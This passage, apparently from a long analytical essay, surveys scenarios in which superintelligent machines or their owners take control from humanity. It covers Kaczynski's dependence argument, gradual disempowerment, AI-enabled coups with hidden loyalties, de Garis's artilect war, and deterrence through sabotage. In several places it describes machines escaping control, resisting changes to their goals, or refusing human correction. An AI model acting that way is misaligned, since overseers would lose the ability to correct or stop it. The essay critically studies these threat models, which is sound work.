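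The camps would then close, whatever the machine's goal. If the goal gave no value to human survival, the labourers would die, as people do in the paperclip scenario, and if it did value people, the machine would have no reason to work them to death.

The argument has two limits. Machines of roughly human ability, without nanotechnology, might need human labour for years while they built up a robot industry. And a machine with no use for human workers might still keep people as pets or performers, or for some other purpose. If engineers built a superintelligence to win as much applause as possible, it might hold an audience captive.

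People enslaved for their labour could end their enslavement as long as the machines needed that labour, because workers can strike or wreck things. (Warwick's machines presumably trim human brains to prevent this.) Workers lose that leverage once robots can do the work, so this kind of slavery would more likely lead to some other outcome than last permanently. People kept as pets could remain so for as long as their owners wanted.

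Bostrom suggested in 2002 that scenarios like Warwick's may seem more likely than they are because people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels. A film in which everyone suddenly dies, with no enemy to fight, would not be much fun to watch. He called this distortion "good-story bias" and recommended giving more credence to boring possibilities.

### Kaczynski's argument about dependence

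A much less dramatic possibility troubled Joy in 2000. It came from a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge", which Kurzweil had reprinted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Readers learned only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski, a mathematician by training, killed three people and wounded many others in a seventeen-year bombing campaign. The passage comes from a manifesto that he got published in 1995 by offering to end the bombings.

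One of Kaczynski's bombs gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he also "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He began handing friends the book and watching their reactions as they discovered who had written the passage. Nothing in the passage justifies hurting anyone, and whether its argument is sound does not depend on who wrote it.

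Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, so that no human work is necessary. Either the machines then make all their own decisions, or some humans keep control of them. If the machines decide, he thought control would pass to them in this way:

1. Society and its problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
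2. People let machines make more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for humans to make intelligently.
4. The machines are now in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

He suggested that people would drift into a position where they had no practical choice, rather than hand over power on purpose or have machines seize it. He refused to guess how the machines would then behave, and wrote only that humanity would be at their mercy.

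This argument holds even if a superintelligence has no use for human labour. That would be a reason to doubt that machines would enslave people, since a slave-owner has to want something from the slaves, but in this argument people want something from the machines. If the machines have no use for human workers, people are worse off, because they cannot bargain by refusing to work. The argument also does not depend on machines having ambitions, on nanotechnology or on a sudden leap in intelligence.

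Warwick had made a shorter version of the argument in his 1997 article, where he wrote that nobody could switch off the internet because it was too big and people were too dependent on it. Andrew thought Warwick was premature in expecting a deliberate takeover, but he took dependence more seriously. His example was the millennium bug, a widespread fault in how computers stored dates, which many people then expected to bring down financial systems.

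Switching off the machines would be suicide if people needed longer to get a system running that they could manage themselves than they could live on stored food, fuel and medicine. If a country has six weeks of stores and its engineers can restart the power stations and food deliveries by hand in two, people can survive the shutdown, though those two weeks would be very unpleasant. If the last people who knew how to do this have died and training new ones takes five years, the stores will run out first. The time needed to restart grows each year as skills lapse, even though nobody has decided that it should.

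Kaczynski treated the shutdown as all or nothing, but people could replace one system at a time or go back to an earlier version of the software. They could also keep *T* short by paying people to practise skills they hope never to need, as airlines do when they train pilots to fly without the autopilot.

His fourth step also has a gap, because people can depend on someone without being under their control. Airline passengers cannot fly the plane, and locking the pilots out of the cockpit would be suicide. But the passengers chose the destination, can tell whether they have reached it, and can use another airline next time. People who rely on machines keep some control as long as they can judge the results and replace whatever produces them. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if they also lose one of these powers, and he did not show how that would happen.

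### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent.

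If machines replace people in most of these roles, the second source of influence disappears and the first weakens. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Even the cruellest governments of the past relied on people, so those people had some influence, and a regime that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

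*Gradual Disempowerment* also explains why people might delegate more than they want to. In Kaczynski's scenario, people hand over decisions because machines make better ones. In the paper's account, a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. The companies that gain can then spend money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Firms and students may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over. In the shutdown example, *T* would then begin to grow before the machines were doing the job.

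Kulveit and colleagues called the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and thought it could end in human extinction. But their evidence is mainly an account of incentives, which people can change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thought fear of AI could provoke major social conflict well before machines could do everything people feared, and that the process might stop, split or reverse. He borrowed the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

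This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the slide as inevitable, though Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and answered "not necessarily" rather than no. Some people already oppose AI. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. But opposition works best while companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. A general strike can bring down a government when machines do 5 percent of the country's work, but it may go largely unnoticed when they do 95 percent.

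If the machines remain obedient, even deep dependence on them could be reversible. People could ask them to train human engineers and to redesign the power grid so that humans could run it. But a country that did this would have a slower and more expensive system than its rivals, so reversal might require an agreement among many countries. It would become impossible if the machines refused to help or if the people in charge no longer wanted to ask them.

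### The dispute of November 2026

Kaczynski did not expect people to hand power to machines deliberately, but by late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should do so.

On November 25, Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that some employees of Anthropic, one of those companies, agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. She also quoted on-the-record remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who said in a February interview that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of handing over authority compare it to adopting self-driving cars. They argue that once a machine demonstrably prevents more deaths than a person would, refusing to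 let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei answered Axios the same day. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), in Newsweek, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, but Axios stood by its report.

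The difference is real, but it does not refute Kaczynski's argument, because the drift he described happens entirely through delegating tasks. A government that lets machines draft its budget, schedule its hospitals and direct its air defences may find that it can't do any of these things itself, even though it never voted to let AI govern. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes is more useful here, since elections are one way for people to judge results and replace whoever is responsible. But voters can't judge results unless they can tell what is going on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quoted, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

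The comparison with cars also works less well for larger decisions. People can find out whether a machine drives better than they do by counting crashes, but they have no agreed way to measure whether it runs a country better, and they disagree about what a country should try to achieve.

In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball (2026) later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the opinions were his own. Jedlička described how such a belief can be self-fulfilling. If depositors expect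 a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Likewise, people who think they are bound to lose control have little reason to bear the burden of keeping it.

On November 30, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. It listed four "guardrails" for an international agreement. Under the first, AI must do what we want, and we must be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This covers the abilities to judge and to intervene, which the people in Kaczynski's scenario lose. The safeguard would be stronger if it also dealt with the consequences of stepping in, because a government may have the legal right to switch off a system that it cannot do without. The word "we" also leaves open who would be in control.

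### Rule by the owners of the machines

The other half of the passage that Joy quoted is about a future in which only some humans keep control of the machines. In that case, Kaczynski expected ordinary people to control their own cars and personal computers while a tiny elite controlled the large systems. He thought this was already true in his day, but that better techniques would give the elite more power over everyone else, and that the masses would become "superfluous" because nobody would need their work.

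Kaczynski described three things the elite might do. A ruthless elite might exterminate the masses. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everyone, meeting their physical needs, making sure they had a wholesome hobby and giving "treatment" to anyone who became dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought life would then be so purposeless that the elite would have to engineer people to stop wanting power over their own lives, and that these people might be happy but would not be free.

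The gentler form of extinction, limiting every couple to one child, would take about a thousand years. The population would halve in each generation, so six billion people would die out after 33 generations of thirty years each. The policy would have to stay in place all that time, even as the rulers changed their minds.

Extermination would be quicker, but Kaczynski gave little reason for it beyond calling the masses a burden. In an economy where machines do all the work, feeding the masses would cost the elite very little. That does not rule out extermination, because people have killed one another when it brought them no material gain. Finney remarked that the villains of history have all been people, and the argument that people project their own malice onto machines does not apply when the rulers are human.

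Rulers have always needed people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. Suppose a dictator needs one soldier or police officer for every hundred people to control a country of 50 million. Any of those half a million enforcers may disobey an order to fire on a crowd. If machines do their work, the dictator needs only the engineers who maintain the machines, and perhaps needs them only for a while.

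Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They argued that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The staff of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup and develop weapons. Their proposals include rules against AI systems assisting in coups, inspections for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the strongest systems. Such coups don't require a superintelligence that dominates the world, so they could happen earlier than the takeovers Bostrom had in mind. A coup in one country might also be easier to reverse, because other countries could oppose it.

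### The first superintelligence and the first upload

Bostrom described a more extreme case in 2002. If the first superintelligence arises suddenly and is powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". This requires one group to be well ahead of everyone else, which is much more likely in a hard takeoff. The group must also be able to make the superintelligence do what they intend, which the makers of the paperclip machine fail to do, because owning a superintelligence gives them no power if it ignores them.

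Progress in making machines obedient therefore reduces the danger of accidental extinction but makes this kind of rule possible. A machine built to follow any order from its owner would serve a tyrant, but one with Yudkowsky's friendly supergoal might refuse.

A single upload that got ahead of everyone else would not have to solve this problem, because it would start with human goals of its own. Bostrom supposed that uploads come before human-level AI, and that one of them makes itself more intelligent by running faster, adding hardware and improving its own design. If it ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, a rival who started a month later would be 83 years behind in thinking time. The upload might then invent weapons or nanotechnology before anyone could stop it.

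Joy found a related worry in *Robot*, where Moravec described how seriously dangerous a human could be "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot".

One upload might not get so far ahead. Thinking faster does not make a chip factory or a laboratory experiment run faster, so the upload might spend much of its 83 years waiting. If many people uploaded at about the same time, as in Hanson's scenario of cheap copies, each would have rivals with similar abilities. The upload might also change as it rewrote its own mind, and nobody knows whether it would become kinder or more selfish.

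These forms of rule could be harder to reverse than any past tyranny, because the usual causes of collapse might no longer operate.

| What has ended tyrannies | Example | Under rule through machines |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Spain after 1975 | An upload does not age, and a machine with a fixed goal needs no successor |
| Soldiers change sides | Romania in 1989 | Obedient machines carry out every order |
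| Other countries win a war | Nazi Germany in 1945 | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| The economy fails | The Soviet Union in 1991 | Production does not depend on workers' cooperation |

Bostrom explicitly set the same condition for another of his disasters, a fundamentalist world government that stops technological progress for good. Such a government would be permanent only if surveillance or mind control protected it from insurrection. He cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known example.

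Even such tools do not guarantee that the regime will be permanent. Several owners might quarrel, and a ruler's grandchildren might be ashamed of the regime. As long as someone can still change the machine's goals, the regime can reform. If the founders give a superintelligence the unalterable goal of preserving their rule, it would resist any change to that goal for the same reason that a paperclip maker does, and even the founders could not undo it. That would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition unless the founders' values happened to be very good.

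The obvious protection is to keep any single group from getting far ahead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But according to Kulveit and colleagues, competition pushes companies and governments to remove humans from their decisions. Having many rival AI developers makes control by one owner less likely, but it also makes people more likely to become dependent on AI without anyone having chosen that outcome. Limits that bind all developers could reduce both dangers, but whoever enforced them would also hold a great deal of power.

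## War over whether to build superintelligence

Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains, expected the worst killing to come before any machine was powerful enough to rule people. He thought some people would insist on building superintelligent machines, others would do anything to prevent it, and the two sides would go to war. He described such a war in a *Wired* interview that Finney (1997) summarised for a mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. His fullest early account is *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), an earlier version of the book he published in 2005.

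### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He estimated that a human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second. He thought that by about 2020 engineers would be able to store one bit on a single atom and switch it in a millionth of a billionth of a second. A few cubic centimetres of such material would process 10³⁹ bits a second, far more than all the brains on Earth. That date has passed and memory chips still use many thousands of atoms per bit, but his forecast of war depends only on machines clearly surpassing people.

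He called those who want to build artilects Cosmists. Building them would be a kind of religion for Cosmists, who would care little about the fate of one species on one small planet compared with the creation of gods. Their opponents, the Terrans, would fear that artilects might swat people like mosquitoes. Nobody could rule this out, because engineers would have to evolve such complex circuits by trial and error, without understanding them. The risk would be zero only if nobody ever built artilects.

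The Cyborgs would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some people hoped that this would end the dispute, but de Garis thought it could work only if everyone changed at the same rate. An implant the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the computing power of the brain around it. Terrans would regard its owner as an "artilect in human disguise", and would be even more frightened because they could not recognise one at a distance.

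### The case for a first strike

Terrans would lose to artilects, so they have to strike before any exist, while their opponents are still human. The Cosmists can foresee this and arm themselves, which gives the Terrans a reason to strike sooner. De Garis thought Terrans would accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people.

Suppose six billion people are alive and a strike against the Cosmists kills five million. The strike saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extermination by more than about 0.08 percentage points, and anyone who took the danger seriously would expect a reduction that large. But de Garis was sure the Cosmists would fight back. If the strike sets off a war that kills three billion, it has to lower the chance of extermination by more than 50 percentage points to save lives on average.

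De Garis also thought that a Terran victory would not last. A new generation would want to build superintelligence again, and there might be several wars before the Cosmists finally won. If so, a Terran first strike would kill billions of people and delay superintelligence by only a few decades. Terrans who believed his whole forecast would have a good reason not to launch one, though frightened people may not think it through.

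De Garis described two ways the war might start and called the details speculation. In the 2001 text, something goes badly wrong, perhaps because a household robot poisons its owners' drinks, and the United Nations tries to ban further progress. Countries that depend on selling robots, such as Japan, resist for a time. A few hundred Cosmists then hide on an asteroid, posing as miners or a religious order, and develop weapons such as microscopic machines that destroy human brains. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten each other until war breaks out. In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, the Terrans instead seize a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists quickly respond.

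Both versions require slow progress. De Garis conceded that if a machine suddenly improved itself far beyond human level, it could escape control in seconds and the dispute would become irrelevant. He expected decades of gradual progress because neuroscientists would have to work out the brain piece by piece. The two sides could use those decades to arm, but they could also negotiate, inspect each other's laboratories or change their minds, and he gave little reason why all of that should fail.

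Even a war that killed a third of humanity would not necessarily be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition, because billions of people would survive and could rebuild. In his terms, the war would be a "bang" if the weapons killed everyone, and a "crunch" if victorious Terrans permanently suppressed advanced technology.

### The curve behind "gigadeath"

De Garis called a war with billions of dead "gigadeath". He got the figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. World population also grew over this period, so the table adds approximate populations to help compare the share of people killed. It also includes two wars that he left out.

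| War | Deaths | World population | Share killed | On his graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic wars | 1 million | 1.0 billion | 0.1% | Yes |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | at least 20 million | 1.2 billion | 1.7% | No |
| First World War | 20 million | 1.8 billion | 1.1% | Yes |
| Second World War | 50–100 million | 2.3 billion | 2–4% | Yes |
| Korean War | about 3 million | 2.5 billion | 0.1% | No |

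Across his three points alone, the share killed rises steeply, so population growth does not account for the trend. With the other two wars included, the share killed is higher in the 1850s and 1860s than in the First World War, and after 1945 it falls back to its level in the Napoleonic Wars.

Three data points also barely constrain the forecast. If deaths grow at a constant rate from the Napoleonic wars to the Second World War and then on to 2090, the war would kill about 4 billion people using the lower figure for the Second World War and more than 17 billion using the higher one. The same calculation with the share of the world population killed gives between 70 and 300 percent, and anything above 100 percent is impossible. De Garis noticed that his curve was approaching the size of the human population. He drew the "tragic conclusion" that humanity would nearly wipe itself out to avoid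 being wiped out, but he could have concluded instead that the growth in deaths would have to slow.

His other totals were also imprecise. De Garis put twentieth-century political deaths at about 200 million in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) and at about 300 million in 2008. The difference, about 100 million, is as large as his highest figure for the Second World War.

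A better argument for gigadeath would start from the weapons. The nuclear arsenals of the 1980s could probably have killed more than a billion people, and later weapons might kill more. But we can't infer how likely a war is from how many people it could kill, and the countries that held those arsenals never used them against each other.

### What the audiences voted for

After his lectures, de Garis asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe us out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes. The votes usually came out between 40/60 and 60/40, and he thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

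The votes show that many people who have just heard a brain builder describe godlike machines will accept, in the abstract, some risk of extinction to get them. But people who choose to attend such a lecture don't represent humanity as a whole, and the question didn't state a probability of disaster or let them answer "later" or "only if we can make it safe". Small differences between audiences mean little, since even if opinion were evenly divided, about one in five audiences of fifty people would split 60/40 or more unevenly by chance.

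Raising a hand for one side also doesn't show that a person would kill for it. De Garis found most people, including himself, highly ambivalent. He also expected fear to turn the majority into Terrans once the machines came close to human level. If he was right about that, the even split that was supposed to make the war bitter would be gone before the war began.

### A Cosmist who raised the alarm

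De Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. To explain his private view, he imagined a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and Beethoven's Ninth would then never have existed. He thought that stopping at the human level would be a similar loss, and that people can no more appreciate what artilects might create than a mouse can study general relativity.

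He wrote that one true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, so failing to build it would be a greater tragedy than human extinction. He admitted that this sounds monstrous. He did not explain how he got the number, but it matches his 2008 paper's figure for how many times more an asteroid-sized artilect could compute than a brain. Processing speed is a poor measure of worth. By his own estimate for the brain, the largest supercomputers of the 2020s process at least a hundred times as much as a person, and nobody would let a hundred people die to save a supercomputer. The comparison with bacteria is also weaker than it looks, because bacteria had no plans or children to lose and could not object.

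Hugo de Garis warned the public because he dreaded what his work might lead to and wanted humanity to have the choice of stopping people like him in time. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he did not want to go down in history as the "father of gigadeath". He kept building because he thought dangerous machines were decades away and useful ones much closer.

In a June 2000 mailing list discussion of a forthcoming television documentary about the artilect war, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that de Garis and Joy seemed to enjoy "getting in front of television cameras and acting concerned". He saw no sign that either man cared about preventing the holocausts they predicted, and thought they chose their predictions and remedies for dramatic effect. He also ridiculed the idea of a conflict between "Cosmists" and "Terrans".

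Some evidence supports the charge of showmanship. De Garis wrote that an earlier campaign for men's liberation had taught him how to push an ideology in the media, and he had helped found a small film company called Artilect Productions. But he said he wanted a film because few people would read his book, and even if he enjoyed the publicity, his forecast could still be right. Yudkowsky did not explain in his message why he considered the forecast unrealistic, though he could have argued that the hard takeoff he expected would leave no time for two camps to form.

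### The nanotechnology arms race

States might also go to war over the tools that a superintelligence was expected to use. Bostrom, drawing on work by Mark Gubrud, described two ways in which molecular nanotechnology could be less stable than nuclear weapons. It could create arms race instability, where each rival always does better by building more weapons, and crisis instability, where each does better by striking first.

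Self-copying factories would make both problems worse. If a country's stock of weapons doubled every day, a week's head start over an evenly matched rival would give it 128 times as many weapons. An inspector's report would be out of date within a day.

To see how crisis instability works, suppose a country has a 60 percent chance of surviving if it strikes first, a 10 percent chance if its rival does, and is safe if neither attacks. Waiting is then safer if the country thinks the probability of an attack is below 44 percent, and striking is safer if it thinks the probability is higher. Its rival faces the same choice, so a rumour that one side fears an attack gives the other side reason to fear one too. Nuclear powers largely avoided this problem by hiding missiles in submarines, which made retaliation nearly certain and removed the advantage of striking first.

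Bostrom thought it would be considerably easier to make a destructive replicator than a defence against one, so attackers would probably have the advantage for a period. He took little comfort in people being able to foresee the race, since people had also predicted the nuclear arms race.

### Bostrom's case for pre-emption

The same paper defended striking first in one extreme case. In that case, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a device that can make almost any object atom by atom. Plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, defences are far off, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom argued that the only option would be to stop the technology from spreading until defences were ready. Responsible countries would agree to temporary limits and monitoring, and would put pressure on countries that refused. If persuasion failed,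 they would have to use force.

Bostrom called this a responsibility that "must not be abrogated". He argued that even a country that had attacked nobody would commit an act of aggression by going ahead without adequate regulation, because it would endanger the world more than by firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the intervention should use no more force than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the country's people. He wanted public debate well in advance, because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen the danger, and the first visible sign of this one might be the catastrophe itself.

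This resembles the Terran argument, but Bostrom was not a Terran. His example concerned nanotechnology, and he wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could help build the defences. He also set stricter conditions, including a high probability of catastrophe if nobody acts.

If those conditions hold, the argument is hard to reject, but it is difficult to know whether they do. In 2003, a year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The country best able to enforce a ban may also own the leading laboratory, in which case it would be judging its own competitors. And one strike might not be enough, since Bostrom thought that no ban could prevent every breach and that a single breach could be fatal.

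### Deterrence between AI powers

De Garis expected defence ministries in the United States and China to drive the development of intelligent machines, because neither would risk letting the other get ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) addresses the same rivalry. It proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. Unlike the Terrans, who object to advanced AI as such, these states are building it themselves. Each fears what a rival would do with a superintelligence, and what the superintelligence would do if the rival lost control of it.

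*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) described how such sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and the corruption of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It suggested that this situation "may be a default", because states could simply start sabotaging their rivals if doing so is easy enough. Unlike the wars described above, a cyberattack that ruins a training run need not kill anyone.

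Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections was that the threat of attack may not deter states. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or is attacked, but if it carries on, it might succeed before anyone stops it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argued that the race creates the danger whether or not anyone adopts their scheme, so agreed warnings, inspections and limited responses are better than improvised attacks.

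States would also need to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at fully autonomous AI research, in which machines design their successors without human help. David Abecassis objected that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that it would last months or years according to most projections.

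Even if the transition is slow enough to leave time for a strike, there may be no clear occasion for one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expected superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no obvious moment to attack. People and AI systems now share the work of AI research, and nobody may be able to name the day people stop contributing. Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

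He also thought the comparison with nuclear deterrence was backwards. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas this scheme depends on first strikes that work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

By September 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former national security adviser, wanted the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development, according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). The plans would cover cyberattacks and bombing raids on Chinese data centres. WinFuture's headline called this an *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal") (2026). Stokes described strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war,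 according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

Mazarr proposed that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the country resilient rather than trying to win the race or slow it. This resilience corresponds to the submarines in the example of the two nervous rivals.

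Hendrycks and Khoja warn against this kind of hardening because a rival may see it as a bid for dominance. The disagreement depends on whether the greater danger is a war that starts over a misjudgement or a superintelligence that its makers cannot control. Well-protected data centres make everyone safer from such a war, but they could also prevent anyone else from stopping the superintelligence.

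## Outcomes judged worse than extinction

In 1993, Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result of the singularity, but added that it "may not be the scariest possibility". He asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He thought a posthuman world would have plenty of jobs for minds of roughly human ability, which might run inside autonomous devices or handle the lower functions of a much larger mind, somewhat as the spinal cord handles reflexes.

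Some of these minds might do nothing except digital signal processing, such as removing noise from a phone call. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-mindedly devoted to a task that people today would put them in a mental hospital. Even if they weren't flesh and blood, they could be the closest thing left to what we now call human.

Warwick's labour camps would close once robots could do the work more cheaply. Vinge's workers are software and might be the cheapest way to do the work, so their servitude could last much longer. But Vinge did not write that they would suffer. A mind that wants only to do its task may be content, and one that only filters signals may feel nothing. Whether this future is worse than extinction depends largely on what the workers would experience, if anything.

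### The hell polis and the lone aggressor

Yudkowsky described a case without that ambiguity in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he discussed Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Nearly everyone in the novel is an upload living in a "polis", a computer perhaps a few metres across that holds trillions of minds or more. Everyone is free, immortal and rich, and nobody goes to war. Yudkowsky did not see why the peace would hold, whether or not the best possible defences could withstand the best possible attack.

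If a community could seal itself off completely, it could become a "hell polis", in which a ruling class creates and tortures trillions of minds and nobody outside can break in to stop it. A single owner could have enough resources for this. Yudkowsky imagined that each of the six billion people then alive might receive an equal share of the solar system. A six-billionth of the sun's output would power about four quadrillion of the sixteen-watt uploads that Hanson described.

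Yudkowsky's other case concerned superintelligences that arrive one after another, each running a polis by its own definition of friendliness. In his sequence of fifteen, twelve are good, two are "evil solipsists" that keep to themselves, and the last is an "evil aggressor". The aggressor devours everyone in the solar system except those already protected by an earlier superintelligence, and if attack beats defence, they die too. He compared the sequence to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

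If each new superintelligence has an independent chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| New superintelligences | If 1 in 100 is an aggressor | If 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

If each machine were ten times safer, only about ten times as many could be built before the total danger was the same. But the risks would probably not be independent, because builders copy one another's designs. If most of them used the same sound design, a hundred machines might be nearly as safe as one. The calculation also assumes that the good superintelligences do nothing about the newcomers. If they policed everyone who tried to build another, that would be close to the remedy Yudkowsky proposed.

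### The Sysop

Yudkowsky called the remedy the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. A Friendly superintelligence would become the operating system of the solar system and later of all human space. People would own matter and do almost anything they liked with it, but they would control it through the Sysop, as a program reaches a disk through the operating system. Someone who tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at your house, or to create a mind to abuse it, would get an "illegal operation" error. Even if Earth became a refuge for people who wanted to stay biological, he expected the Sysop to remain there unobtrusively, so that nobody could build "a tormentable AI on their home computer".

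He predicted that a Friendly AI would choose this arrangement for its results, and did not propose to program it into an AI. If someone showed that hell polises and aggressors were not real problems, or that a Sysop would not help, his reason for expecting one would disappear.

Having one superintelligence instead of many greatly reduces the danger from aggressors. If one superintelligence in a hundred is an aggressor, a single one brings a 1 percent chance of disaster, while a hundred bring a 63 percent chance. But having only one does not by itself reduce the expected amount of torture. Suppose that one superintelligence in a hundred would torment the minds in its power. Among a hundred polises of equal size, one on average would be a hell, while a single Sysop would have a 1 percent chance of making everywhere a hell. The expected share of minds in hell is the same in both cases, so a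 Sysop lowers it only if its makers can make it more reliable than the rulers of an ordinary polis.

### Failure, exit and consent

Anders Sandberg, a regular on the Extropians list, objected in August 2001 that the Sysop could run into a threat it was unable to handle, and that everyone might then die because it had kept people from dispersing. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute replied that the Sysop would warn everyone it could, and could abandon the scheme if it failed. This helps only with failures that the Sysop notices in time. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override, but wrote in March 2000 that the public anxiety an override would cause outweighed the danger of not having one. He concluded, "We'll just have to get it right the first time", by which he meant a design that could tolerate flaws.

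Sandberg also thought that some threats were undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could determine whether they were dangerous. The Sysop would have to either let some dangers through or forbid everything it could not check, which would limit what posthumans could become. Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything it met to see how it behaved. But running a program for a year does not always reveal what it will do the next year. A detailed enough simulation of a mind would also be a mind, so the Sysop's safety checks could harm the kind of being it was supposed to protect.

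When people felt that the Sysop would take away their freedom, Yudkowsky challenged them to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that it would not allow. Justin Corwin answered in March 2001 that he wanted to model some roughly human-level intelligences to investigate a point in game theory. Most would get hurt, and he would erase them all at the end. Yudkowsky asked whether Corwin would like to discover that he was himself a model in someone's imagination and therefore had no rights. Corwin would have to run the experiment in too little detail to create anyone.

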